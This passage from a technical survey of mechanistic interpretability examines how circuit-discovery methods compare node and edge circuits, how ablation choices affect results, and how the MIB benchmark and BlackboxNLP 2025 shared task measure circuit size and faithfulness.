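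It also leaves open which replacement value to use. Miller and colleagues say this depends on what the circuit is supposed to explain. Zero ablation suits a circuit that should include the components that determine that a name comes next, while mean ablation suits one that only has to pick the right name once that is determined. This guidance helps only if researchers decide what the circuit should explain before they search for it. *Circuit Condensation* selected its circuits under resample ablation, then retested some of the Docstring circuits under mean ablation. The retested circuits from Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored zero, while one from Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92.

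## Converting node circuits into edge circuits and back

Some search methods return nodes and others return edges, so researchers have to convert the results to the same unit before comparing them. They usually convert a node circuit to an edge circuit by keeping every edge that joins two chosen nodes, and convert an edge circuit to a node circuit by keeping every node that still has an edge.

The first rule changes a circuit's size but not its faithfulness. A node test leaves every edge between the circuit's nodes intact, so an edge test that keeps all of those edges gives the same output. The edge count is an upper limit on how many edges the circuit needs, because some of them may do nothing. The second rule can change faithfulness as well as size. A list of nodes implies every edge between them, including many that the search removed, so a score measured on the edge circuit may not hold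 for the list.

The size of the Docstring circuit depends heavily on how its heads are converted into edges. Heimersheim and Janiak found the circuit by hand, and Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) compared it with circuits found by ACDC, the method they introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Connecting all eight hand-picked heads gives 464 of the graph's 1,377 edges (34%). Keeping only the connections that Heimersheim and Janiak thought important, and leaving out two heads that turned out not to matter, gives 37 edges (2.7%). The smaller version is somewhat less faithful, with a KL divergence of 1.1 against 0.83. (KL divergence measures how far the circuit's next-token probabilities are from the model's, and is 0 when they are identical.) Conmy and colleagues describe a 98-edge ACDC circuit as 79% smaller than the head circuit, which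 is correct for the 464-edge version, but the ACDC circuit is 2.6 times as large as the 37-edge version.

### Compiled transformers with a known circuit

Conmy and colleagues also tested their methods on two tiny transformers with known circuits, made with a compiler called Tracr. X-Proportion, from the first section, computes the proportion of x's, and Reverse reverses a list. In the graph they used, the true circuits have 10 and 15 edges, respectively.

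Conmy and colleagues compared three search methods. ACDC tests edges directly. Subnetwork Probing learns a mask for each node by gradient descent, and Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) ranks nodes with a gradient-based attribution method. To score Subnetwork Probing and HISP on edges, they kept every edge between two chosen nodes.

X-Proportion is small enough to follow by hand. Take the input y, x, z, x, w. The first MLP block, MLP 0, marks the x's, giving 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. A head in the second layer averages the marks up to each position, so its result at the last position is 2/5. The head receives the marks from MLP 0. It also needs the token positions to determine which characters come earlier, and it reads those directly from the input.

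If the head's query, key and value count as one input, these four nodes have six possible edges.

| Edge | What the model uses it for | Needed under zero ablation | Needed under resample ablation | Kept by the node rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to MLP 0 | the characters | yes | yes | yes |
| MLP 0 to head | the marks | yes | yes | yes |
| Head to output | the proportion | yes | yes | yes |
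| Input to head | the positions | yes | no | yes |
| Input to output | nothing | no | no | yes |
| MLP 0 to output | nothing | no | no | yes |

The fourth edge, described in the first section, carries only positions, so whether it belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation used.

All four nodes matter, so even a perfect node search returns all six edges after conversion. That is two too many if zero ablation defines the true circuit and three too many if resample ablation does. A stricter threshold would not fix this, because the rule in effect gives each edge the score of its less important node. Subnetwork Probing and HISP include the input by default, and every circuit needs the output, so the useless edge from input to output ranks ahead of edges the model needs. Miller and colleagues point out the general problem that two nodes can both be important while the edge between them is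 not.

Conmy and colleagues measured how well each method ranked the true edges above the false ones, using the area under the ROC curve. A perfect ranking scores 1. A random ranking would normally score about 0.5, but the researchers joined the points on each curve pessimistically, so scores can fall well below that. They also scored node rankings.

| Method and ablation | X-Proportion, nodes | X-Proportion, edges | Reverse, nodes | Reverse, edges |
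|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, zero | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subnetwork Probing, zero | 1.000 | 0.829 | 1.000 | 0.801 |
| ACDC, resample | 0.750 | 0.679 | 0.312 | 0.200 |
| Subnetwork Probing, resample | 0.818 | 0.525 | 0.375 | 0.193 |
| HISP, either | 0.909 | 0.679 | 0.750 | 0.577 |

These scores separate errors caused by the conversion from errors caused by the choice of ablation. Conmy and colleagues defined the true circuits as the edges needed under zero ablation. In the second row, the search also uses zero ablation and finds the right nodes perfectly, so the drop to 0.829 and 0.801 comes from the conversion alone. ACDC needs no conversion, but its edge scores still fall from 1.000 to 0.679 and 0.200 when it switches to resample ablation, so that loss comes from the choice of ablation.

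Miller and colleagues removed both errors. They adapted Subnetwork Probing and HISP to score each edge directly, and they redefined the true circuits as the edges needed under resample ablation, which all three methods used or approximated. All three then recovered both circuits perfectly. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) instead matched its method to the original versions of both circuits, searching over edges with zero ablation, and recovered them perfectly.

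However, Conmy and colleagues say they randomised the positions in their corrupted inputs because their methods otherwise missed the parts of the circuit that depend only on position. If the runs in the table used those inputs, the position edge should have been detectable, and something else must have lowered ACDC's scores.

In the trained language models, converting nodes into edges seems to do much less harm. With resample ablation and KL divergence as the search metric, Subnetwork Probing scored 0.842 on nodes and 0.823 on edges for IOI, and 0.928 on nodes and 0.937 on edges for Docstring. But the reference circuit for IOI was partly built by conversion too. Wang and colleagues had drawn edges between groups of heads, so Conmy and colleagues connected every member of one group to every member of the next. They also kept all the edges between these heads and the MLP blocks, the input and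 the output, which gave 1,041 edges in total. A search that connects everything to everything is likely to agree with a reference built in a similar way, so the small difference is weak evidence that the conversion is harmless.

Other researchers reused the rule in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024), applying it to HISP when comparing a new method with older ones.

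### Masks on nodes and masks on edges

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, used both conversion rules in one comparison. Their own method searches for nodes of several sizes at once. In GPT-2 small it puts a mask on each attention block (all the heads in one layer), each MLP block, each head, each MLP neuron, and each coordinate of the head and MLP outputs. That makes 55,464 masks. Each mask m lies between 0 and 1 and mixes a unit's activation on the clean input with its activation on the corrupted one:

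$$h = m\,h_{\text{clean}} + (1 - m)\,h_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Training adjusts the masks to keep the circuit's output distribution similar to the model's, to put the right answer's logit above the wrong one's by a set margin, and to close as many masks as possible. The researchers then round every mask to 0 or 1. If a block's mask is 0, they also set the masks of everything inside the block to 0.

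Bhaskar and colleagues' Edge Pruning puts the masks on edges instead. It uses the rule for edge ablation from the first section, except that each mask can take any value between 0 and 1 during training. Every node then receives its own mixture of clean and corrupted inputs, so the software has to store all earlier outputs separately rather than as one running sum. As a result, Edge Pruning used 33 GB of memory on GPT-2 small when Haider and colleagues measured it, against 6 GB for node pruning. Bhaskar and colleagues also give each node a mask, because it was hard to reach small circuits by training edge masks alone. An edge survives only if its own mask and its sending node's mask are both open.

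To count the nodes in an edge circuit, Haider and colleagues treat a node as pruned only if it has no edges left, except that they also drop heads whose value input has been pruned and nodes that no longer connect to the output. To count the edges in a node circuit, they assume that all surviving nodes are fully connected. The first rule maximises an edge circuit's node count and the second maximises a node circuit's edge count, so each rule favours the method that needs no conversion.

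On the IOI task, Edge Pruning removes 43% of the heads and no MLP blocks, with a KL divergence of 0.169. Node pruning removes 76% of the heads and half of the MLP blocks, with a KL divergence of 0.466. The circuit from node pruning is much smaller when measured in nodes but slightly larger when measured in edges, because node pruning removes 93.73% of the edges and Edge Pruning removes 94.77%.

The table also includes two other edge methods from the same comparison. Edge Attribution Patching (EAP) ranks edges by the basic gradient estimate, and DiscoGP learns masks over edges and individual weights. The full-connection column shows the result of applying the first conversion rule to all four circuits. This calculation uses the surviving heads and blocks that Haider and colleagues list for each layer, and the graph with 32,491 edges.

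| Method | Heads kept (of 144) | MLP blocks kept (of 12) | Edges kept, as reported | Edges kept if fully connected | KL divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node pruning | 34 | 6 | 6.3% | 6.0% | 0.466 | 95.8% |
| Edge Pruning | 82 | 12 | 5.2% | 35.2% | 0.169 | 95.2% |
| EAP | 116 | 12 | 3.3% | 66.5% | 2.447 | 0% |
| DiscoGP | 59 | 12 | 1.5% | 19.5% | 6.687 | 93.1% |

The two edge figures for node pruning should be equal. They would nearly match if Haider and colleagues also counted three edges inside each head, as the ACDC software does.

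The order of the methods depends on the column. Node pruning has the largest of the four circuits by reported edges but the smallest under full connection, where Edge Pruning's circuit is almost six times as large. The KL divergence of 0.169 was measured on the circuit with 5.2% of the edges. Nobody measured it for the 82 heads and 12 MLP blocks with all their connections restored, so the 0.169 and the 43% of heads removed describe different circuits. Restoring extra edges can change a score a great deal, as Makou and colleagues showed with their copying circuits.

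### Few edges, many nodes

Pruning can remove nearly all of a model's edges and still leave nearly every node in the circuit, because each node has so many edges. In GPT-2 small, the MLP block in layer 5 has 78 possible incoming edges and 223 outgoing ones. If one incoming and one outgoing edge survive, and the outgoing edge leads on to the output, the whole block counts as kept even though 99.3% of its edges are gone. Haider and colleagues write that competing methods fail to capture the sparsity of MLP blocks. But removing a block's last edge lowers Edge Pruning's edge count by one, the same as removing any other edge, so the survival of all 12 blocks is poor evidence that the task needs them.

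The zeros for MLP neurons have a similar cause. Node pruning removes 73.6% of the MLP neurons on IOI, while Edge Pruning and EAP remove none. Those two methods can't remove part of a block, so every surviving block keeps all 3,072 of its neurons. About 50 of the 73.6 percentage points come from the six blocks that node pruning deletes entirely, and the other 24 come from neurons inside surviving blocks. The edge count doesn't reflect this finer pruning, because a block with half its neurons has as many edges as a complete one.

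DiscoGP circuits can also keep similar shares of a model's edges but very different shares of its nodes. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reports one circuit that keeps 2.87% of the edges and 17.2% of the nodes, and another that keeps 3.15% of the edges and 84.4% of the nodes.

Bhaskar and colleagues report circuits with more than 99.96% sparsity, compared with 94.77% in the table, but these circuits come from CodeLlama-13B, a model more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 small, on a task of evaluating expressions such as "(not False) and True". The two circuits have 1,041 and 1,464 of the model's 3,872,820 edges. When tested with the kind of prompt used to find them, they come within 2.75 and 2 percentage points of the full model's accuracy.

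The percentage is so high partly because the model is so large. The reference circuit for IOI also has 1,041 edges, but in GPT-2 small that is a sparsity of about 97%. The percentage also doesn't measure how many components take part. CodeLlama-13B has 40 layers, each with 40 heads and an MLP block, which makes 1,640 components. If every component kept one outgoing edge, the circuit would have 1,640 edges and a sparsity of 99.96%, but measured in nodes it would be the whole model. The 1,041-edge CodeLlama circuit can't include every component, but with that many edges it could have anywhere from 27 densely connected heads to 1,041 components, or 63% of the model.

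### What a fairer comparison would need

Every method in the table has a setting that trades size against faithfulness, and Haider and colleagues compared the methods at different points on that trade-off. Edge Pruning's IOI circuit has just over a third of the node-pruned circuit's KL divergence, so one could presumably shrink it and still match the node-pruned circuit's faithfulness. In their own experiments, Bhaskar and colleagues varied the target for edges but held the target for nodes largely fixed, and they did not try to find the smallest number of nodes Edge Pruning could use.

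The training goals also differ. Edge Pruning's is only to match the model's output distribution, while node pruning's also rewards a clear margin between the two names. This may help explain why the node-pruned circuit has a higher logit difference (5.0 against 3.6) but a worse KL divergence. The node-pruned circuit also keeps none of the 12 attention heads in layer 11, where Edge Pruning keeps 11, so it loses a negative name mover, which may contribute too.

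The results differ on the other two tasks. On gendered pronouns, where the model completes "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't" with "he", Edge Pruning removes more edges than node pruning (98.9% against 94.7%) and has a much lower KL divergence (0.070 against 0.337). Node pruning still removes three quarters of the MLP blocks, while Edge Pruning removes none.

Node pruning has its strongest result on the greater-than task, in which the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1743 to the year 17" with a number above 43. It keeps nine heads and six MLP blocks. Its circuit has fewer edges than Edge Pruning's (0.8% of the total against 1.25%) even under full connection, which overstates its size, so this size advantage does not depend on the conversion rule. The KL divergences are close, at 0.048 for node pruning and 0.044 for Edge Pruning, and node pruning has the higher accuracy.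 The gap in heads is less certain. Edge Pruning removed 75% of them according to the main results, but the layer-by-layer list for the same task shows 74 remaining, which would mean it removed 49%.

Haider and colleagues also measured how much treating a node circuit as fully connected overstates its size, by pruning the edges inside node-pruned circuits. For IOI, the share of edges removed rose from 93.4% to 97.1%, so more than half of the edges credited to the node circuit were unnecessary. KL divergence hardly changed, from 0.644 to 0.626, while accuracy fell from 98.4% to 96.1%. For gendered pronouns, they could remove three quarters of the edges left after node pruning.

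The IOI result can be roughly compared with Edge Pruning at a similar circuit size. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on a dataset that also had 30 sentence templates and got a KL divergence of 0.25 with 96.6% of the edges removed. The node circuit with its extra edges pruned has a KL divergence of 0.626 with 97.1% removed. The test sentences differed, but starting from edges seems to give the more faithful circuit at this size. Starting from nodes gives a much shorter list of parts to study, though, as Haider and colleagues acknowledge, their masks do not show which of those parts exchange information.

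DiscoGP is harder to compare with the other three methods because it uses zero ablation, as Haider and colleagues note, while the others use resample ablation. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), which builds on DiscoGP, describes the same zero-ablation set-up. In Haider and colleagues' test, DiscoGP's IOI circuit picks the right name 93.1% of the time but has a KL divergence of 6.687. It separates the two names well, but its probabilities over the whole vocabulary differ greatly from the model's. Yu and colleagues report KL divergences between 0.003 and 0.076 for six of their own circuits. The choice of task can't explain so wide a gap, and the two teams probably calculated the divergence differently or tested the circuits under different conditions.

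## The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark's common measure of size

Converting a circuit to another unit means adding or dropping parts of it. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), Mueller and colleagues leave each circuit in its own unit and measure its size in edges. They also score search methods rather than single circuits, by testing a series of circuits from each method, ranging from very small to the whole model.

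The benchmark covers four language models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt (MCQA), and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), which has an easy and a challenge set. Mueller and colleagues test a model on a task only if its accuracy on that task is at least 75%.

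### The price of a unit

The price is called the weighted edge count:

$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v)\in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|}$$

The sum runs over the edges in the circuit C. N_u is the set of hidden-vector coordinates in the output of the sending node u, and N_C is the set of coordinates that the circuit keeps. Each edge from u is weighted by the fraction of u's coordinates that the circuit keeps, so an edge counts as one if the circuit keeps all of them and as a quarter if it keeps a quarter. The total for a circuit made only of edges is therefore its number of edges. For circuits made of nodes, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) state in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that including a node is equivalent to including all of its outgoing edges. Dividing the total by the number of possible edges gives the size as a percentage of the model.

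In GPT-2 small, a head in layer L can send its output to three inputs of each head in every later layer, to the MLP block in its own layer and each later one, and to the final output. That makes 36(11 − L) + (12 − L) + 1 edges, or 409 − 37L. A head in layer 0 therefore counts as 409 edges, which is 1.26% of the graph's 32,491, while a head in layer 11 counts as two. The two heads have the same number of weights and write vectors of the same length, but their measured sizes differ by a factor of about 200 because a head's size depends on how many later components could use its output, whether or not they do.

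A single coordinate adds much less to a circuit's size. The output of a GPT-2 head has 768 coordinates, so one coordinate of a layer-0 head counts as 409/768 of an edge, or about half.

Two circuits can have the same size and behave very differently. The toy network from the first section has five edges: two from the input, two from A and one from B. Suppose a circuit keeps everything except the smaller of A's two coordinates. The input's edges count as 2, B's edge as 1, and A's two edges as a half each, for a size of 4. A circuit that keeps everything except the edge from A to B also has a size of 4. The first circuit scores 92% and the second 133%. If we rotate A's axes by 45 degrees and again keep only one of A's coordinates, the size is still 4, but the circuit scores 100%.

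### Edges to nodes outside the circuit

The rule in words and the formula can give different sizes for the same node circuit. Read literally, the rule in words counts every edge that each node in the circuit could have, including edges to nodes outside the circuit. Those edges have no effect in the test, because the experimenter overwrites the output of the node at the far end. The formula counts only edges "in C", and one could reasonably say that an edge belongs to a circuit only if both its ends do.

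In the toy network, a circuit of A alone counts as 4 of the 5 edges on the literal reading, two from the input and two from A. If both ends of an edge must be in the circuit, it counts as 2.

The difference is large in GPT-2 small too. The 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found for IOI have 3,641 outgoing edges. The 12 MLP blocks, which they left running, have 2,454, and the input has 445. The literal reading counts all 6,540 of these edges, or 20.1% of the model's edges. The other reading counts only the 1,770 that join two nodes in the circuit, or 5.4%. The literal reading fits better with Mueller and colleagues' interpretation of their results, which attributes the weakness of node circuits to the number of edges each node adds.

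### Two scores over a range of sizes

For each method, the benchmark takes circuits at up to 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the model, with the full model as the tenth point. It measures the faithfulness f of each and combines the results into two scores, where s is the circuit's size as a share of the model:

$$\text{CPR} = \int f(s)\,ds \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int |1 - f(s)|\,ds$$

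The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve. Higher is better, even when faithfulness exceeds 100%. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 100%. Its ideal value is 0, and faithfulness above 100% counts against a circuit as much as faithfulness the same distance below.

CPR and CMD usually measure different circuits, even for the same method and task. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) explain in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* that the benchmark's software ranks edges by their signed attribution scores for CPR and by the absolute values of those scores for CMD. Edges that push towards the wrong answer therefore come last in the CPR ranking but may come near the top of the CMD ranking.

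The benchmark ablates by resampling from a fixed counterfactual input for each test sentence. It measures the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the answer that would be correct for the counterfactual. With everything ablated, the counterfactual's answer has the higher logit. If the logit difference is 3 for the full model and −3 for the empty circuit, a circuit that gives both answers equal logits scores 50%, and a circuit with a logit difference of 9 scores 200%.

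The spacing of the ten sizes determines how much each counts. If straight lines join the points, the circuits have these weights in both scores:

| Circuit size | Edges in GPT-2 small | Weight in the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 32 | 0.05% |
| 0.2% | 64 | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 162 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 324 | 0.75% |
| 2% | 649 | 2% |
| 5% | 1,624 | 4% |
| 10% | 3,249 | 7.5% |
| 20% | 6,498 | 20% |
| 50% | 16,245 | 40% |
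| 100% | 32,491 | 25% |

The full model always scores 100%, so a method whose circuits all score zero still gets a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. A random ranking has a CMD of exactly 0.75 on IOI in GPT-2 small, which suggests the weights are right.

Small circuits have little effect on either score. The part of the curve below 5% of the model is 0.049 wide, so it adds at most 0.049 to CMD as long as faithfulness stays between 0% and 200%. A method could have zero faithfulness at every size up to 2% of the model, match the model perfectly from 5% onwards, and still have a CMD of 0.03. Yet the Edge Pruning circuits that Zhang and colleagues tested on IOI had fewer than 270 edges, or 0.8% of the model, and scored 100% under resample ablation. A method that found circuits like these would improve its CMD by less than 0.03 over one that needed 1,624 edges. The benchmark measures how well a method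 ranks the model's parts overall, but barely measures whether it can find the few dozen or few hundred that a person could study.

### Nodes against edges

Mueller and colleagues find that edge circuits do better than node circuits. On IOI in GPT-2 small, CMD is 0.27 for the best node method and 0.03 for its edge counterpart. On the ARC challenge set with Llama 3.1, the scores are 0.67 and 0.22. Both methods estimate importance with integrated gradients and are tested with the same ablation, so this is a cleaner comparison of units than those between Edge Pruning and node pruning.

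The CPR results are less one-sided. The table gives the benchmark's baseline scores for the same two methods, as Arad and colleagues list them.

| Task | Model | CPR, nodes | CPR, edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.76 | 1.85 |
| IOI | Qwen-2.5 | 0.29 | 1.63 |
| IOI | Gemma-2 | 1.52 | 3.20 |
| IOI | Llama 3.1 | 0.42 | 2.08 |
| Arithmetic | Llama 3.1 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| MCQA | Qwen-2.5 | 0.77 | 1.16 |
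| MCQA | Gemma-2 | 1.71 | 1.64 |
| MCQA | Llama 3.1 | 1.87 | 1.05 |
| ARC, easy | Gemma-2 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| ARC, easy | Llama 3.1 | 0.26 | 1.04 |
| ARC, challenge | Llama 3.1 | 0.26 | 0.98 |

Edges score better than nodes on eight of the eleven rows, often by a wide margin. Nodes score better on multiple-choice questions in Gemma-2 and Llama 3.1, and the two tie on the easy science questions in Gemma-2.

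A high CPR can mean that the circuits' faithfulness is far above 100%. The full model contributes 0.25 to every score, so to reach a CPR of 1.85 on IOI in GPT-2 small, the nine smaller circuits must average about 214% faithfulness, weighted by the shares above. For Gemma-2's 3.20, they must average about 394%. These circuits separate the two names far more strongly than the model does, as the hand-drawn IOI circuit did when Miller and colleagues ablated its edges.

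The type of ablation can affect the score as much as the unit does. When the benchmark's basic edge method estimates importance with mean ablation instead of counterfactual ablation, its CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small rises from 0.03 to 0.29, slightly worse than the best node method. The benchmark tests both versions with counterfactual ablation, so the mean-ablation version is tested with a different ablation from the one used to choose its circuits.

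### Does the price of a node explain the gap?

Mueller and colleagues attribute the weakness of node circuits to the many edges that each added node brings with it. This explanation certainly holds for the smallest circuits. If the sizes are read literally, as shares of the edge count, a single layer-0 head in GPT-2 small has more edges than the first four sizes allow, and so does the input, with 445 edges. Even if the sizes were shares of the node count, 0.5% of 158 nodes is less than one node.

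But circuits below 5% can account for at most about 0.05 of the 0.24 gap between nodes and edges on IOI in GPT-2 small. If the amount each node adds to measured circuit size explains the rest, it must do so in the larger circuits.

On this task, a node method could plausibly find a respectable set of heads and still get a poor score, because edges to excluded nodes count towards its circuit's size. The hand-found circuit with its MLP blocks counts as about 20% of the model, and in the retest by Zhang and colleagues it scored 64.4% under resample ablation. If a node method's circuits scored zero up to 10% of the model, matched that result at 20%, and were perfect at 50%, its CMD would be 0.22, not far from the 0.27 of the best node method. If the measure left out edges to excluded nodes, the same heads would count as 5.4%, and the method's CMD would be 0.17 or better, because it could include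 more heads at 10% and 20%. This calculation is only rough, because the two teams used different prompts.

The way the common measure counts a node's size is a weaker explanation for the node method's result on the ARC challenge set. If all the method's circuits up to 20% of the model scored zero, they would contribute 0.35 to its CMD of 0.67. The remaining 0.32 would have to come from the 50% circuit, whose score would then differ from the full model's by at least 80 percentage points. The method's CPR of 0.26, almost the same as for circuits that do nothing, suggests that the 50% circuit scores below the full model rather than above it.

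A circuit with half the edges can still leave out many nodes, because early nodes use so many edges. In GPT-2 small, half the edges are enough to include every node in the last eight layers, or the input and every node in the first three. A node method that selects mostly early layers could therefore leave out most of the model even at 50%. However, each node accounts for a much smaller share of the edges in a larger model. If each head in Llama 3.1 has three inputs, the graph has 1,592,881 edges, and a layer-0 head uses 0.19% of them, compared with 1.26% in GPT-2 small. If the gap came mainly from having to add many edges at once with each node, it should tend to shrink in the larger model, but the gap for Llama 3.1 on ARC is almost twice as large as the gap for GPT-2 small on IOI. This suggests that the gap has another main cause, but the tasks differ, so the comparison doesn't settle the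 question.

The multiple-choice results also support this. A node adds as much to a circuit's measured size on that task as on any other, yet in Llama 3.1 node circuits still have a higher CPR than edge circuits, so the quality of the ranking must matter too. As in the toy network, a node that helps the output through one edge and hurts it through another gets a middling score, and a node method can only keep both edges or drop both.

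A direct test would keep each circuit's nodes fixed, delete the edges it does not need, and recalculate its size. Haider and colleagues did this outside the benchmark and found that more than half of the edges counted in their IOI node circuit were unnecessary. Repeating this on the benchmark's node circuits at every size would separate the effect of unused edges from the effect of choosing the wrong nodes.

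### A model with a known circuit

Faithfulness does not measure whether a method found the right edges, so the benchmark includes a fifth model, from a collection called InterpBench. Mueller and colleagues trained this model to contain a known circuit, so they can check a ranking of edges against the true ones, using the area under the ROC curve.

| Edge method | Ablation used to estimate importance | InterpBench (higher is better) | CMD, IOI in GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
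|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients over activations | counterfactual | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Basic gradient estimate | mean | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Basic gradient estimate | trained constant | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Basic gradient estimate | counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | counterfactual | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Random ranking | none | 0.44 | 0.75 |

All five methods do much better than chance on both measures, but their rankings differ. The two methods with the worst CMD come second and third on InterpBench, and integrated gradients over inputs, the strongest baseline overall on the language models, comes last of the five there. Neither ranking refutes the other, because they come from different models and InterpBench is a single small one. But the differences show that a low CMD is weak evidence that a method would recover the true edges.

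*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on InterpBench's known circuits to test whether AI agents can explain what a circuit's components do once someone has located them.

### The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, ran a competition based on the benchmark in 2025. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. The methods focused on edges and paths, so the competition did not retest the gap between nodes and edges.

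The best entry from Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), described in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averages the edge scores from three gradient methods and from a version of Edge Pruning that starts from one of those methods' scores. On the private test set, it raised average CPR over three model-task pairs from 1.59 to 1.83, while average CMD stayed at 0.03. On IOI in GPT-2 small, CPR rose from 1.89 to 2.43, so the circuits overshot the model by more than before.

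The official results can make the entries' progress on CMD look greater than it was. Arad and colleagues list the baselines next to the entries under the private test heading, but the baseline numbers match those Mondorf and colleagues give for the public test. On the private test, the strongest baseline had CMD scores of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.05, not the listed 0.03, 0.02 and 0.08.

Nikankin and colleagues kept the usual attribution scores and changed how they chose edges from them. They recalculated the scores on ten random resamples of the data and found that 9.1% of nonzero edge scores changed sign at least once on IOI in GPT-2 small. Their improvements were to drop edges with unstable scores, reserve part of the budget for edges that help the right answer, and replace the usual greedy search with an exact optimiser. The greedy search starts at the output and works backwards, adding the highest-scoring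 edges that connect to what it has already chosen. The optimiser finds the connected set of edges with the highest total score.

The combinations Nikankin and colleagues chose improved CMD on four of six model-task pairs and CPR on four, mostly by small amounts. On IOI in GPT-2 small, CMD fell from 0.0308 to 0.0294. The optimiser found sets of edges with much higher total attribution scores than the greedy search, but these sets were not much more faithful. The researchers infer that the attribution scores are inaccurate, and that this limits how much a better way of choosing edges can help.

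Their baselines also show how much CPR depends on details of the procedure. Using integrated gradients and greedy selection, they report a CPR of 2.49 for IOI in GPT-2 small and 5.62 in Gemma-2, while the benchmark's scores for integrated gradients are 1.85 and 3.20. The selection step may be the cause, since Arad and colleagues describe simply taking the highest-scoring components at each size. Mondorf and colleagues also say that they could not reproduce the baselines exactly. Differences in CPR between papers are therefore hard to interpret unless one team ran both methods.

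One entry searched for whole paths from input to output, a finer unit than edges. It reached a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small but a much worse 0.57 on the same task in Qwen-2.5, where edge methods score 0.01 or 0.02. The weighted edge count does not count paths separately. If two paths cross at a node, their edges also form two other paths, which the search may not have chosen.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaced the gradients in two of the benchmark's attribution methods with RelP, a different attribution rule, and compared CMD scores for nodes and edges in Llama 3.1.

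### Can the price extend to features?

The weighted edge count gives each coordinate a fraction of a node's weight, based on the fixed number of coordinates in the node. Autoencoder features have no such fixed number. A vector in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 coordinates, but the autoencoders described in the first section have 16,384 or 65,536 features for it. There are at least three ways to extend the formula to features, and they give very different weights.

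- Each feature could cost its share of the autoencoder, or 1/16,384 of a node. About 100 features are active on an average token, so a circuit could keep all of them for 0.6% of the node's price. With the wider autoencoder, each feature would cost a quarter as much, although the language model is the same.
- Each feature could cost as much as a coordinate, 1/2,304 of a node. The active features on one token would then cost 4.3% of the node, but the full set of 16,384 would cost as much as seven nodes.
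- A feature could cost as much as the coordinates it changes. Its direction usually has a nonzero entry in nearly all of them, so one feature would cost almost a whole node.

Error nodes complicate the measurement of size. An error is a full vector with 2,304 coordinates, so the benchmark's rule counts it as a whole node. A circuit that keeps every error node would be as large as the full model before it included any features. If errors didn't count, a circuit could keep much of the model's computation without increasing its measured size.

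The problem is milder for MLP neurons. In GPT-2 small, each MLP block has four times as many neurons as output coordinates, but the architecture fixes the number of neurons, so dividing the block's size among them is at least a stable convention. Features have no such convention, so anyone who places feature circuits on the benchmark's scale has to state how much each feature counts toward circuit size.

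### Features and coordinates as places to find a variable

The benchmark does compare features with coordinates, but in a separate track on causal variables, where no score depends on size. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm for the task and tries to find where the model stores one of the algorithm's variables. For addition, the variable might be whether to carry a one. In 18 + 25 = 43, the ones digits add up to 13, so there is a carry, while 12 + 24 has none. The researcher runs the model on 18 + 25 but replaces selected features of one hidden vector with their values from 12 + 24. If those features hold the carry and nothing else, the model should answer 33. The score is the share of examples on which the model gives the predicted answer.

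The table shows the scores Arad and colleagues report, averaged over layers. Two of the methods learn a mask that selects what to replace, one choosing among coordinates and the other among autoencoder features. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns new directions from labelled examples of the variable. The last column shows the scores for replacing the entire vector.

| Variable | Model | DAS | Coordinates | Features | Entire vector |
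|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry in addition | Gemma-2 | 31% | 33% | 32% | 29% |
| Carry in addition | Llama 3.1 | 54% | 47% | 38% | 35% |
| Position of the right choice | Gemma-2 | 77% | 63% | 51% | 44% |
| Position of the right choice | Llama 3.1 | 77% | 66% | 58% | 46% |
| Continent of a city | Gemma-2 | 75% | 66% | 64% | 48% |
| Continent of a city | Llama 3.1 | 75% | 68% | 64% | 53% |
| Language of a city | Llama 3.1 | 63% | 58% | 55% | 47% |

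Features score below coordinates in every row and in the five other comparisons that Arad and colleagues list. Mueller and colleagues conclude that features are no better than coordinates for this purpose, except for the continent variable in Gemma-2. That exception appears only when comparing each method's best layer, where features score 72% and coordinates 71%.

A shortage of training data may explain part of the result. Features do especially badly on the multiple-choice task, which has only 110 training examples, too few to choose reliably among many thousands of features. But addition has more than 30,000 examples, and in Llama 3.1 features still score nine points lower than coordinates on the carry.

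The result also applies only to how well a mask can isolate one variable, named in advance by a researcher, in one vector at a time. A circuit has to pass everything the task needs through many layers, so a unit that is poor at isolating the carried digit could still give a small and faithful circuit for addition.

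## Autoencoder features against neurons in Pythia-70M

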